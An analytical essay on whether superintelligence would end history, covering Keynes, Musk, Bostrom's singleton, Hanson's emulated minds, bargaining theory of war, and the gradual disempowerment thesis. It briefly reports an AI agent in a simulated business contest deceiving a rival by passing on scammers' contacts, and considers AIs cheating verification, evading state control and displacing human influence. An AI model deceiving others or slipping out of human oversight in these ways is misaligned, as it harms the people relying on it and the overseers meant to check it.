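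To argue that the economic problem would end, Keynes divided human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above other people. Keynes admitted that relative needs might be insatiable but thought absolute needs could be met fairly soon, after which people would prefer to spend their energy on something else. A fifteen-hour week would be enough for anyone who still wanted to work. Economics would become a job for specialists, "like dentistry", which is close to what Engels meant by the administration of things.

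Keynes's growth forecast was right. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that by 2011 British output per person was already a little over five times its 1931 level. This happened even though Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and both assumptions failed.

Keynes was wrong about the working week. British men averaged about 48 hours of paid work a week in 1931 and about 35 in 2011, which was still more than twice what he expected. But Crafts points out that Keynes left out retirement. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work, compared with 22.8% in 2011. Expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework rose by 58% over the same period. People took much of their free time in retirement, and they had to keep working until then to pay for it.

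WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) reports research by Thomas Piketty and three other economists on the world since 1800. They estimate that people took 35% to 40% of the long-run gain in productivity as shorter hours and the rest as more output. They say trade unions and workers' parties played a critical part in winning the shorter hours.

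Keynes was therefore partly right. Rich societies do use some of their wealth to work less, and few people in Britain now struggle for subsistence as many did in 1930. But politics decided how much of the new wealth became leisure and who got it, and British politics is no less concerned with economics now that the country is five times richer. Anyone who believes the argument has to argue that superintelligence would bring so much more wealth that this pattern would no longer hold.

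### Musk on the end of money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the boldest version of that claim. He explained why on a podcast in late 2025, as Royle reported in *Bad luck, six-figure earners* (2025). He thinks money is a database for allocating labour. Wages attract people to the jobs that need doing and determine how much each person can buy. If AI and robots could satisfy every human need, there would be no labour to allocate, and money would disappear "as a concept". He recommends Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which very capable machines provide for everyone, as a picture of such a world.

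Elon Musk has repeated the prediction with varying confidence. In September 2026 he told a Chinese state broadcaster that it was not clear to him that money would matter, as Fore noted in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* (2026). He also said that anyone who wanted a castle could have robots build one. In an October post quoted in Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026), he went further and called saving for the distant future "pointless".

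The explanation leaves out that money also rations land, materials and energy, which do not become unlimited when labour becomes free. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes him saying at a forum in November 2025 that electricity and mass would remain constraints. As long as they do, people need prices or some other way to decide who gets what. Mint also reports that in April 2026 he proposed a universal high income paid by federal cheque. That could be temporary, but a government would still decide how much everyone receives.

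Musk's predicted date deserves less weight than his reasoning. Fore points out that Musk has kept pushing the date back and that his pay at Tesla depends partly on delivering a million humanoid robots.

### One authority

The premise about a single authority comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Its singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom regards this as an open question but thinks it more likely true than not.

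His historical evidence is that people have organised themselves into larger and larger units. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation-states, and now states belong to regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with one unit for the whole world.

Bostrom describes several ways this could happen. A state or company with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Governments might also agree to a common authority because they feared what would happen without one, much as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or all advanced societies might come to share the same values.

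Bostrom also describes a route to a singleton that needs no government. A moral code could tell its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. Bostrom would count the code as a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. A treaty among AI systems that could reliably inspect each other would work in a similar way, so the argument can rely on an unbreakable agreement instead of a world government.

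The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Many of the unions that did form had a common enemy, as the American colonies had in Britain, and a world government would have no outside enemy to unite against. Bostrom would answer that a shared danger, such as a war with weapons of mass destruction, could take the enemy's place. He also notes that better surveillance would help a central authority, while cryptography could make one harder to establish.

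A singleton would not necessarily end politics. Bostrom says it could be a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue very different goals and decide together what the republic does. Such a republic might replace markets with planning and then restore them a century later, so its economic order would still have a history even though it had no rivals. History would stop only if the singleton also kept its own basic rules fixed, and whether it could do so is a separate question.

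### Life in a solved world

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what life might be like if all of this went well, without predicting that it will. He imagines a "solved world", a technologically mature civilisation with good government and plenty for everyone, and asks what people in it would have reason to do.

People would lose their jobs, and many of the things they do in their free time could also become unnecessary, because technology could achieve the same ends more directly. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a drug with the same effect, and someone learning a language might have the knowledge put directly into their brain. Bostrom calls this condition deep redundancy. People could also alter their own moods and desires, so nobody would have to be bored.

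He still finds a good deal left for people. They could enjoy themselves, and could appreciate beauty and truth more fully than anyone can now. They could do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they insist on using a club to get the ball into the hole. Other people would provide purposes too. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can write it for you. Some traditions also survive only if their own members keep them going.

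Bostrom's book is a serious answer to Keynes, who dreaded the day when people would no longer have the struggle that evolution had fitted them for, and who thought the idle rich of his time had mostly failed to find anything to replace it. But it gives little support to the claim that history would end, because Bostrom assumes good government and so cannot show that superintelligence would lead to it.

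In *The End of History?* (*The Polish Journal of Economics*, 2024), Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar apply Fukuyama's phrase to the economy at the singularity. They begin with three questions every economy has to answer: what to produce, how to produce it, and for whom. They argue that a superintelligent AI on good terms with humanity could take care of the first two, and that the central problem would then be deciding who gets what is produced.

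The three economists think the answer would depend on who controlled the AI. The sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguished power over things from power over people, and they describe control of a superintelligence as the ultimate form of power over people. If a few individuals had that control, they would probably exploit everyone else. If the AI ruled benevolently by itself, people would be safe but might lose their liberty and sense of purpose. The economists conclude that reaching utopia is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a chosen result.

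Sharma and colleagues separate the three questions too neatly. What an economy should produce depends on whose wants count, which is already part of deciding for whom to produce. They avoid this problem by assuming that the AI would balance efficiency and fairness for society as a whole, but people have always disagreed about what that balance should be. Mechanism design can't settle the disagreement, because somebody has to choose the result before anyone can design rules to produce it. They themselves expect that societies governed with the help of superintelligence could end up with different political systems, as China and the Gulf monarchies have grown rich without becoming liberal democracies. They make a case that some economic questions would end, but they leave the main political question open.

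### Whether the conclusion follows

The argument is not valid as it stands. Its premises rule out new technology, material want and rivalry between political orders as causes of change, but history would stop only if there were no other causes. Fukuyama would say the desire for recognition is another cause, and religious conviction seems to be one too. The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that nothing else can change the basic order.

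The case depends mainly on the premise that a single authority would rule, and on the assumption that it would never change its own rules. Even if technology never reached a ceiling, a world authority could keep the order fixed if it was strong enough to ban any invention that threatened it. It could also ration scarce goods forever, so abundance isn't strictly necessary. But if several independent powers remained, they might go on competing for influence or for unsettled stars, even if technology was complete and everyone was rich. The order could then change whenever one of them gained an advantage.

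The premises about growth and abundance also conflict. Growth could become explosive because machine minds can be copied, but Keynes expected abundance only if population did not increase much. If the copies have needs of their own, they count as part of the population, which could then grow as fast as production. Somebody would have to limit the copying, which again requires an authority that everyone obeys. And when growth reaches its ceiling, everyone will be concerned with how to divide output that no longer grows, as Karnofsky notes about a stagnant economy.

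### A ceiling on technology and a ceiling on ideas

Critics can also object that technology may run out while culture and ideas do not. The 26 letters and a space can form roughly 10⁸⁵⁹ different texts of 600 characters, about the length of a sonnet. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, the meaningful texts would still far outnumber the atoms in the galaxy. A civilisation whose technology had reached the limits of physics could keep writing new poems for as long as the stars lasted.

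This refutes the claim that nothing new would happen. But a defender of the argument can accept endless novelty of this kind, as Gehlen did, because the standstill would be only in the basic political and economic order. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers whether the greatest discoveries might run out even if smaller novelties never end, since a civilisation can discover evolution by natural selection only once.

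The objection has more force when the new ideas are political. Opponents of slavery concluded that it was wrong without needing a new machine, and their campaign helped change the economic order of several empires. A defender could reply that there are only so many workable ways to run a society and that a superintelligence could examine them all. Even if it could, choosing among them depends on what people value, which art, religion and argument can change. In a world republic with free elections, a new moral idea could still bring down the old order. To predict a standstill, a defender has to suppose that the authority would prevent people from acting on such ideas, or that people would stop having them.

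### A permanent order and a good one

If every premise is granted, the argument shows that history would come to a standstill, but not that it would reach a goal, because no premise establishes that the last order would be the best one. The hopeful version needs that claim. One could try to support it with Fukuyama's view that liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition, or with the hope that a superintelligence would work out what is best for people and help them achieve it.

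The long trend towards larger political units is no reason to expect a good outcome. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom calls the belief that evolution can be trusted to take humanity in good directions because its results so far are impressive "Panglossian", after Voltaire's foolish optimist. The same caution applies to political evolution, because states have often grown by conquest, and winning wars is a poor test of how well a government treats people.

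Removing all rivals also makes mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom notes that when a single country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its competitors overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere that does better. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and millions left. Under a bad singleton there would be nowhere to go and nothing to compare it with. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies for this reason. People would then be more likely to find the best form of society, but only if the singleton let them adopt what they found, in which case the basic order would still be changing.

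## The case that history would continue among new kinds of agents

The prediction that superintelligence would bring a final order depends mainly on one authority taking control. If none did, superintelligence might start a new period of history, with more actors, faster change and more complicated institutions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out this possibility in unusual detail. He begins with economic growth, which he thinks has changed speed abruptly at least twice.

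### Three speeds of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to two million years of estimated world product, the total value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates come from population, on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. He found that a few periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, describe the record well. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals.

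| Growth mode | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |
| Possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

World output has been doubling about every 15 years, and the lower figure for industry comes from how he combines the modes. He takes total output to be (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the outputs of an old mode and a new one. When *a* is 1, this is simple addition. When *a* is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, and the economy switches suddenly. When *a* is close to zero, the modes complement each other and the change is slow. The best fit for *a* is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farms more productive. On this model the industrial transition is still under way, and growth has not yet reached its full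 speed.

The figure for the next mode assumes that growth speeds up by as much as it did in earlier transitions. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson predicted a looser range for the doubling time, from a week to a month. But he also wrote there that growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and dividing a 15-year doubling time by those numbers gives three weeks to three months.

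The evidence for all this is thin. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. His model fits the data much better than a single curve of ever-faster growth, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, but its eight adjustable numbers would help it fit almost anything. Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that continuous acceleration could also explain why growth is so much faster now. When Hanson tested his models using only the data up to 1900, a simpler version predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he prefers predicted only 22-fold. His estimates of when the next mode should arrive range from 1963 to 2162. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another transition within a century.

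He has a separate reason to expect machines to cause the acceleration. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an invention that replaced human labour would affect the whole economy, while even a large improvement in mining or transport would affect only a small part of it. Factories could then make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from the National Bureau of Economic Research, "weak links" elsewhere in the economy would probably slow the acceleration.

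Faster growth matters to the argument because earlier shifts to faster growth brought new institutions. In the *Introduction* to his book on the next era, Hanson says that farming expanded war, trade, law and class, and that industry brought nations people identify with and firms that employ hundreds of thousands. Communities grew too, from forager bands of 20 to 50 people to farming villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in urban regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, so if that pattern held, the next would be about a trillion. Hanson calls such predictions fantastic, and nobody should rely on the number. But the record gives some reason to think that another shift this large would change present institutions.

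### An economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes one possible next era. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to copy, that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them much, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies ordinary economics and social science to this scenario.

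Wages collapse because an employer who likes one worker can make a million copies. Once about 1,000 people have been scanned and their copies compete for jobs, nearly all wages fall to within a factor of four of what it costs to run an em. The copies of each person form a clan, which finances its members, bargains for them and is legally responsible for them. Temporary copies do most of the work. An em makes one for a task of an hour or so, then deletes or retires it. Humans live away from the em cities and support themselves mostly with investment returns.

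This world has a lot of politics. Ems crowd into a few enormous city-states. Faster ems cost more to run and have higher status, so ems divide into social classes by speed. One vote for each em would work badly, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. Clans form shifting coalitions to control firms and cities, and the firms and cities try to limit this lobbying. He expects fewer small wars than now but more big ones.

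A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. Hanson guesses that the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. In that time, em cities could rise, fight and reform their constitutions.

The picture depends on brain emulation arriving first. Hanson thought other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then. Since he wrote, AI has advanced mostly by training programs on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. This weakens the details, because the ems' rivalries and loyalties come from their being copies of people.

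A critic in Econlib (2016) asked why even ems would be much like us. Employers could choose whom to copy and would presumably choose humble workaholics who never complain, so Hanson's comparisons with ordinary human behaviour would fail. This is a good criticism, and Hanson's own account of competition supports it. But docile workers would not end conflict between the clans and cities they worked for, just as kings with obedient soldiers have still gone to war.

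*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, contains a broader objection. Standard economics assumes that humans are the consumers and that a state enforces property rights. But AIs might own capital and spend it on their own goals, and the state might be unable to restrain them. They might also change what people want, as parents can change what a five-year-old wants. These possibilities make it hard to trust any forecast of wages or prices. But insecure property would give everyone more to fight about, so they do not make a world without politics more likely.

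### The present as a dreamtime

Hanson thinks people expect too much from the future because they treat their own period as normal. In his blog post *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that this period is a brief exception. People in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, their world changes very quickly, and a single global economy connects them. Wealth protects them from the results of their mistakes, so they can act for a long time on beliefs and values that would once have ruined them. His main example is that rich people have few children.

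He expects this to end because, like Karnofsky, he thinks growth must eventually run into physical limits. Groups that have many children would outgrow the others until income per person fell back towards subsistence. Distance would also divide people again. If a signal took a billion years to cross space and musical fashions changed every ten years, no fashion could be universal.

A commenter on the post replied that the powerful would restrict reproduction wherever it caused trouble. In the *Introduction*, Hanson answers that limits with gaps favour whoever is best at evading them, so only strict and universal control would work. He concedes that many local governments might each hold their own territory and enforce similar rules, which could prevent universal poverty without a world government.

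His account of the far future qualifies his case for faster change. He thinks useful inventions will eventually become so rare that nobody notices progress. Many separate societies would remain, each with its own customs and conflicts, as among foragers. Any one of them might fall, but new kinds of political order might stop appearing, which is close to what Gehlen meant by crystallisation.

### Markets of artificial agents

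AI can take the form of many separate agents without copying brains. Companies already sell programs that can browse the web, write software and buy things for their users. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect such programs to form an economic layer where they trade and coordinate too quickly for people to supervise directly.

They call this a sandbox economy, after the sealed environments in which programmers test software, and they classify it by whether people designed it or it grew up by itself, and by how separate it is from the human economy. They think that on the present course it will grow up by itself and have a very porous boundary with the human economy. A crash among trading agents could then destroy human savings, and people who could afford better agents might get richer at the expense of the rest.

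Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions to divide resources fairly, markets directed towards shared goals, and systems for establishing trust and accountability. Agents need these because they act for people who want different things. If two agents try to book the last hospital appointment, there has to be a way to decide which one gets it. The proposals show that a society of agents could have many political questions to settle. However, they concern markets that people can still steer, and they do not establish that superintelligence will remain divided among many agents.

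Fukuyama gives a reason to doubt that anyone could design the right institutions in advance. When Walker asked him whether a superintelligence could devise a better political order than liberal democracy for today's world, he thought it unlikely, because political knowledge depends so much on local circumstances. He expects future political systems to evolve through trial and error, as past ones did. If he is right, institutions for citizens who can copy themselves overnight would also take a good deal of trial and error, since nobody has experience governing such citizens.

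### What keeps politics going

Agents of any kind have politics when they want different things, need the same scarce resources to get them, and cannot make one agreement that settles everything. David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that people needed rules about property only because goods are scarce and generosity is limited.

Agents who all wanted the same outcome could still disagree about how to reach it, but evidence could settle that disagreement. If nothing they wanted were scarce, each could pursue its own goals without competing with the others. If they could verify and enforce every promise, they could bargain once over a contract that covered every future event, and after signing it they would have nothing left to negotiate.

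Greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove the differences in what agents want. It might if there are moral truths that any sufficiently capable mind would discover and obey. Otherwise, a more capable agent is just better at getting what it already wanted. The most serious objection to the idea that there would be many parties with different goals is probably that an AI could avoid disagreement by filling the world with copies that shared its own.

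Speed makes such unity harder to keep. Hanson calculates that ems a thousand times faster than humans would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet without noticing a delay. A mind a million times faster than ours would wait what felt like a day and a half for a reply from the other side of the Earth. It would have to let its distant parts make their own decisions, and they would learn different things. They might still keep the same goals if their designer had made those goals stable enough.

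### Why rational agents fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should prefer to agree on the likely result rather than fight. Suppose agents A and B dispute a territory worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would inflict losses of *c*ᴬ on A and *c*ᴮ on B. War is then worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B. Both do better if A peacefully receives any share between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both prefer any share between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

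In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that rational states would prefer to war. He finds essentially two reasons why they might still fight, which Patel (1999) summarises in a reading note. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to uphold a deal.

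Private information can eliminate the range of acceptable bargains. In the example, suppose B wrongly believes it has a 70% chance of winning. B will demand at least 0.6 and A at least 0.5, which together exceed the territory's value of 1. A could try to correct B's mistake, but B knows that A would claim to be strong even if it were weak.

Software might let rivals prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. Hanson imagines two ems (emulated human minds), A and B, each putting a copy of itself into a sealed computer he calls a safe. The copies can tell each other everything, but only a single yes or no leaves the safe. A's copy could reveal a secret weapon to B's copy, which would report only that A was telling the truth. Both sides would have to be sure that the safe did not leak and that neither copy had been specially prepared to deceive, and agents able to build such a safe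 might also be able to cheat it.

AI systems already mislead competitors in some settings. A reader's comment under *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* quotes a report on Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest in which AI agents often ask each other for help. Claude Opus 4.6 gave scammers' contact details to a competitor that had asked it for good suppliers. This is only one anecdote, and it comes from a contest with a winner, but disputes over resources often have winners too.

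Fast growth would make it harder to uphold deals. If two agents start with equal strength, and one doubles its economy every month and the other every two months, the faster one is eight times as large after six months. If the chance of winning a war matches each side's share of their combined economy, the slower agent's chance has fallen from one in two to one in nine. If each side again loses 0.1 by going to war, fighting now is worth 0.4 to the slower agent. Waiting would get it at most about 0.21, because the faster agent would rather fight than concede more. Six months of good terms would hardly make up for the difference.

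Both agents would be better off if the faster one could promise to divide the territory equally forever, and an AI might be able to write such a promise into its own program. But the slower agent would need to know that its rival could not later rewrite the program or build a successor not bound by the promise. Superintelligence could therefore make war less likely by improving inspection, or more likely by causing sudden changes in power, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

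Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If so, faster thinking could make wars more frequent. Agents that thought a thousand times faster than people and fought only once in a hundred years of their own time would still start a war about every five weeks of ours.

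### Merging goals instead of fighting

Some writers on AI think that superintelligent agents could merge so that they no longer had to trust a rival's promises. Two AIs with different goals would jointly build a successor that gave some weight to both sets of goals, check its design together, and hand over their resources to it.

The successor is usually supposed to maximise a weighted sum of the two AIs' goals, but this doesn't always produce a compromise. Suppose one AI wants as many stars as possible for telescopes, the other wants as many as possible for forests, and each values every star equally. If the successor gives telescopes a weight of 0.51 and forests 0.49, it will use every star for telescopes, which the forest builder would never agree to. A weighted sum produces a compromise if each AI values additional stars less as it gets more of them. Otherwise the AIs would do better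 to divide the stars by treaty or draw lots.

They would also have to agree on the weights. Many different weights are better for both sides than war, so they could not choose among them just by recognizing that war is wasteful. Each would want to enter the negotiation looking as strong as possible, so private information would again be a problem. The process resembles negotiating a constitution and could fail for some of the same reasons.

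If every powerful agent merged, the result would be a singleton, so merging is a possible route to the end of history. The claim that they would merge without conflict assumes that they can verify each other's designs before any of them has enough to gain by attacking, and that nobody will later build a new agent with goals that the merger left out.

### Agents that want no recognition

Walker asked Fukuyama what political order would suit a society of "non-thymotic, Spock-like AIs", meaning AIs with no desire for recognition, like the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, and suggested market-oriented authoritarianism. Fukuyama replied that such a society was "never going to happen". It is unclear why he ruled it out, since he had said earlier that a programmer could make a machine act angry without feeling anger. It is also unclear whether the dealings of such agents would count as history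 in Hegel's sense.

On Kojève's reading of Hegel, the struggle for recognition drives history, so conflicts among AIs that wanted only resources would not continue it. These AIs would fight only when they stood to gain, and a defeated one would feel no humiliation. Their rivalry might be more like competition between species than like the French Revolution, and Hegel denied that nature has a history in this sense because he saw only repeating cycles in it.

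Marx's theory gives a different answer because it requires only conflict over production. If some AIs owned the computers and others had to work to rent them, they would form separate classes, and the social order could break down even if nobody wanted respect. Modern science, the other force that Fukuyama says drives history, would also continue. Such a society could change its basic order repeatedly without getting any closer to freedom.

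An AI with no desire for recognition might still seek it to achieve other goals. It would be better able to achieve them if courts upheld its contracts and other agents recognized its right to own property. But an AI that wanted legal standing only for profit would give it up for enough money, which people who want to be treated as equals usually will not do.

Even if AIs were indifferent to recognition, people could fight for it on their behalf. Walker imagined millions of people becoming convinced that AIs are conscious and deserve political rights, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced about one of his company's models. A campaign to free the AIs would still be a struggle over recognition. Ems would want recognition themselves, because they would be copies of people who wanted it. History in Hegel's sense would be in doubt only if everyone who cared about recognition had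 disappeared or lost all influence.

### Whether it would still be our history

A critic can object that this case is no longer about human history. If wolves died out and ants went on fighting, the history of wolves would have ended. Similarly, a war between machines would not necessarily continue human history, even if it involved many parties and complicated treaties.

History has continued through large changes in who takes part. Goths and Franks took over much of the western Roman Empire, and historians still trace Roman law and the Church through the kingdoms those peoples founded. The two periods are connected because the newcomers inherited institutions, beliefs and quarrels. Ems, which are emulations of scanned human brains, would inherit even more. They would remember growing up in human families, and some might still want to win arguments they had started before the scan.

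It is less clear what other AIs would inherit. Walker calls them our descendants "in a cultural sense", and those that learn from human writing do absorb much of human culture. But a system could know everything about the Reformation without caring which side was right. Whether its disputes grow out of ours seems more important. The disputes of agents that trade for human owners do at first, because they concern human property under human laws. Their successors' disputes might have less and less connection to ours, so that human history ended gradually, on no particular date.

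The objection does succeed against the extreme case, in which machines have discarded every human institution and compete over distant stars for purposes no person ever had. Simon would call that unprecedented change, because a new subject would have displaced the old one. It would still not be a standstill, since the order among the machines could keep changing, though people would no longer have any part in it.

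## The case that history would continue but no longer be human

People could lose their part in history even if machines never founded a civilisation of their own and nobody seized power. Companies might go on trading and parliaments might go on sitting while people had less and less influence over what they did. Vinge and Harari only named this ending, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could happen. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop needing human participation.

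### Why institutions serve people at all

Today's institutions give people roughly what they want much of the time. Kulveit and colleagues offer two explanations. People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also need people. A company needs workers, so it has to pay them, and their pay makes them customers. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't afford to ruin or enrage too many of them. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

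People who have no vote can still benefit when others need their labour, as happened in medieval England. After the Black Death, Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level. But so many labourers had died that employers broke the law to get workers, and wages rose.

However, needing someone's work protects that person only if they can withhold it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold, but treated them brutally. Pensioners, by contrast, do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anything else, because they vote and because other voters expect to grow old. These cases suggest that need is only one of several reasons institutions serve people, and nobody knows how well the other reasons would protect people without it.

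### How AI would remove the need

In the economy, competition pushes firms to take people out of their decisions, because a firm that keeps them will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide. Young people will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes firms rely on AI even more. As wages shrink, ordinary customers will have less influence over what firms produce, and more of the economy may consist of AI-run firms selling to each other.

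Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

Governments would also need people less. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as an elite KGB unit did in August 1991 when it declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated forces might never refuse, and governments could use automated surveillance to stop a protest before it began. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them.

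The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Their example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in another company's model. This is weak evidence that culture could continue without people, since people did most of the spreading and the harm was small, but it does show that a pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

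Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other, because the influence they have on one another can serve any purpose. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies also used their profits for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them.

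### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a government taxes earnings at 40% and is considering a £5 billion training scheme. Today the scheme would raise people's earnings by £20 billion over their working lives, so the treasury would get back £8 billion, a gain of £3 billion. Once AI does most of the work, the same training might raise earnings by only £5 billion. The treasury would then get back £2 billion, a loss of £3 billion. Spending the money on power lines for data centres might pay much better. Even if ministers care about their citizens as much as before, officials will have a stronger case every year for cutting the scheme.

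Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a government came to depend on AI firms as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, a general strike would threaten at most a quarter of its revenue, while a few firms could endanger the rest by threatening to move their data centres abroad.

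Voters without jobs would probably demand a basic income, and the government might grant it. Ministers could then threaten to stop paying anyone who caused trouble. The AI firms could spend part of their profits lobbying for lower taxes and persuading the public that the arrangement was fair.

The elections in this example still work. A party that promised to restore the training scheme could win and restore it, at a cost the country could easily afford. The change in revenue therefore weakens people's position, but they would be powerless only if their votes also stopped mattering. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen if politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft for them and carry out their decisions, because voters would then be electing people who no longer really made the decisions. That is possible, but the loss of tax revenue does not make it inevitable.

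### Why people might resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in them makes matters worse, but real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, as people notice what is happening, form movements and fight. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Expecting to lose control to AI could likewise cause a large social conflict before AI could take over anything.

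Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the transition would be smooth. Industrialisation produced unions, socialist parties and eventually welfare states, none of which the factory owners had planned. But those movements won largely because workers could stop production and conscripts could refuse to shoot. People resisting AI would have the same leverage only while the economy and the army still needed them. The objection therefore makes the early stages harder to predict, but it is much weaker evidence that people would recover their influence later.

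Kulveit and colleagues argue that even in the early stages, a country that restricted AI to protect its citizens could fall behind one that did not, so the most powerful countries might be those whose people had the least influence. An international agreement could prevent this, but it would have to hold while the gains from breaking it kept growing.

### Landowners, oil states and conquered peoples

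Humanity as a whole has never lost its influence, so the evidence comes from groups that lost their importance while others kept theirs. Kulveit and colleagues mention one such group, the landed aristocracy of England, as a warning to people who expect to keep power by owning capital.

In 1800 landowners dominated both houses of the British Parliament and held much of the country's wealth. They were well placed to own the industrial economy too. But factories and railways grew much faster than farm rents, and much of the new wealth went to people who had started with little. In 1846 a Parliament still full of landowners repealed the tariffs that protected their grain prices. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to permanently block legislation, though no revolutionary government had confiscated the estates.

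The comparison supports relative disempowerment fairly well. Owning most of the old kind of capital does not guarantee owning most of the new kind, especially when founders can expand using their own profits without needing to sell shares to outsiders. A modern saver, unlike a duke in 1800, can buy a fund that holds thousands of companies, but such funds usually exclude companies that have not yet sold shares to the public.

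The comparison gives less support to the idea of absolute disempowerment. Most aristocrats stayed comfortable, and a few families who owned land under London or coal under their fields became richer than ever. Their successors were also people like themselves, who bought country houses and married into the old families. AI systems would have no such reason to preserve the position of the people they overtook.

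Drago and Laine prefer to compare a future state with one that lives on oil or minerals. Such a state has less reason to educate its people or build them roads, because it doesn't need their taxes. The comparison tests the mechanism more directly, since these states really do need their citizens less. Outcomes among them vary widely, as political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog show in a passage Drago and Laine quote. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services rapidly and cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

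Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a Marxist-led revolt in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to buy popular support. If rich autocrats are generous because they fear revolt, automated police could remove that reason as well.

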